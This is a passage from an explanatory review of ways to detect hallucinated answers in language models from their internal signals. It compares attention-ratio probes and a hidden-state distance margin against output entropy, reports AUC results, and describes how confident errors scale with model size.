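With averages of 0.03 and 0.01 per token, the ratio is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. A simple classifier uses the ratios from all heads to find claims that the supplied text does not support, but it does not detect whether the training data supports them. The classifier also worked on other tasks, and a version trained on a 7-billion-parameter model could be used on a 13-billion-parameter one without retraining.

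The evidence that SAT Probe transfers is limited. The shared probe was trained on all seven question types it was tested on, so the test included no unfamiliar type. Even so, for the largest model, its AUC was lower than the separate probes' on every type.

Liang and colleagues use hidden states, the vectors inside the model, instead of attention weights. For each learned fact i, they average the final-layer vectors from several versions of the question to get a centre mᵢ. They then measure how far the vector h for a new question lies from the nearest centre:

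margin = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

A small margin suggests that the model is recalling a stored fact. The margin was below 32 for correctly recalled codes and above 104 for invented ones. Output entropy was a poorer guide, because the model produced about 13 per cent of the invented codes with almost no uncertainty. A limit on entropy strict enough to catch every invented code would also have rejected 99.5 per cent of the correct ones, whereas a limit on the margin could have caught them all without rejecting any correct codes.

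| Test | AUC for margin | AUC for output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented codes, 450 queries | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| Real facts, 196 queries | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.858 | 0.656 |

The first two tests do not show how well the method would work in ordinary use. The margin performed worse on TruthfulQA, a harder test that asks about common misconceptions, and on misleading reasoning questions. When the prompt contradicted a code the model had learned, no measure taken at the first digit reached an AUC of 0.75. In those cases the vector was usually closest to the right stored code, but the model still produced a wrong one.

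The method also needs a centre for every fact it should accept. A true fact without a centre might look like an invention, and building a complete set of centres for a general-purpose model would be difficult. A myth the model has learned could also have a centre, because the margin measures closeness to something stored, not truth.

Liang's team argues that internal measures will matter more as models grow. Across 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, larger models gave fewer false answers, but a greater share of those answers came with almost no uncertainty. Confident errors rose from less than 0.5 per cent of answers in the smallest models to about 18 per cent at 14 billion parameters. The team describes the confident share of false answers with a formula:

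C = exp(−c/Δ)

Δ is the average gap between the two highest logits when the model is wrong, and c is about 5.9. The confident share is 14 per cent when Δ is 3 and 55 per cent when Δ is 10.

Output probability was less useful in the larger Llama-2 model for some questions and more useful for others. Between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for film directors but rose from 0.82 to 0.91 for the birth years of basketball players. These were base models, whereas Liang's comparison used instruction-tuned ones, so the results could differ because of later training as well as the questions.
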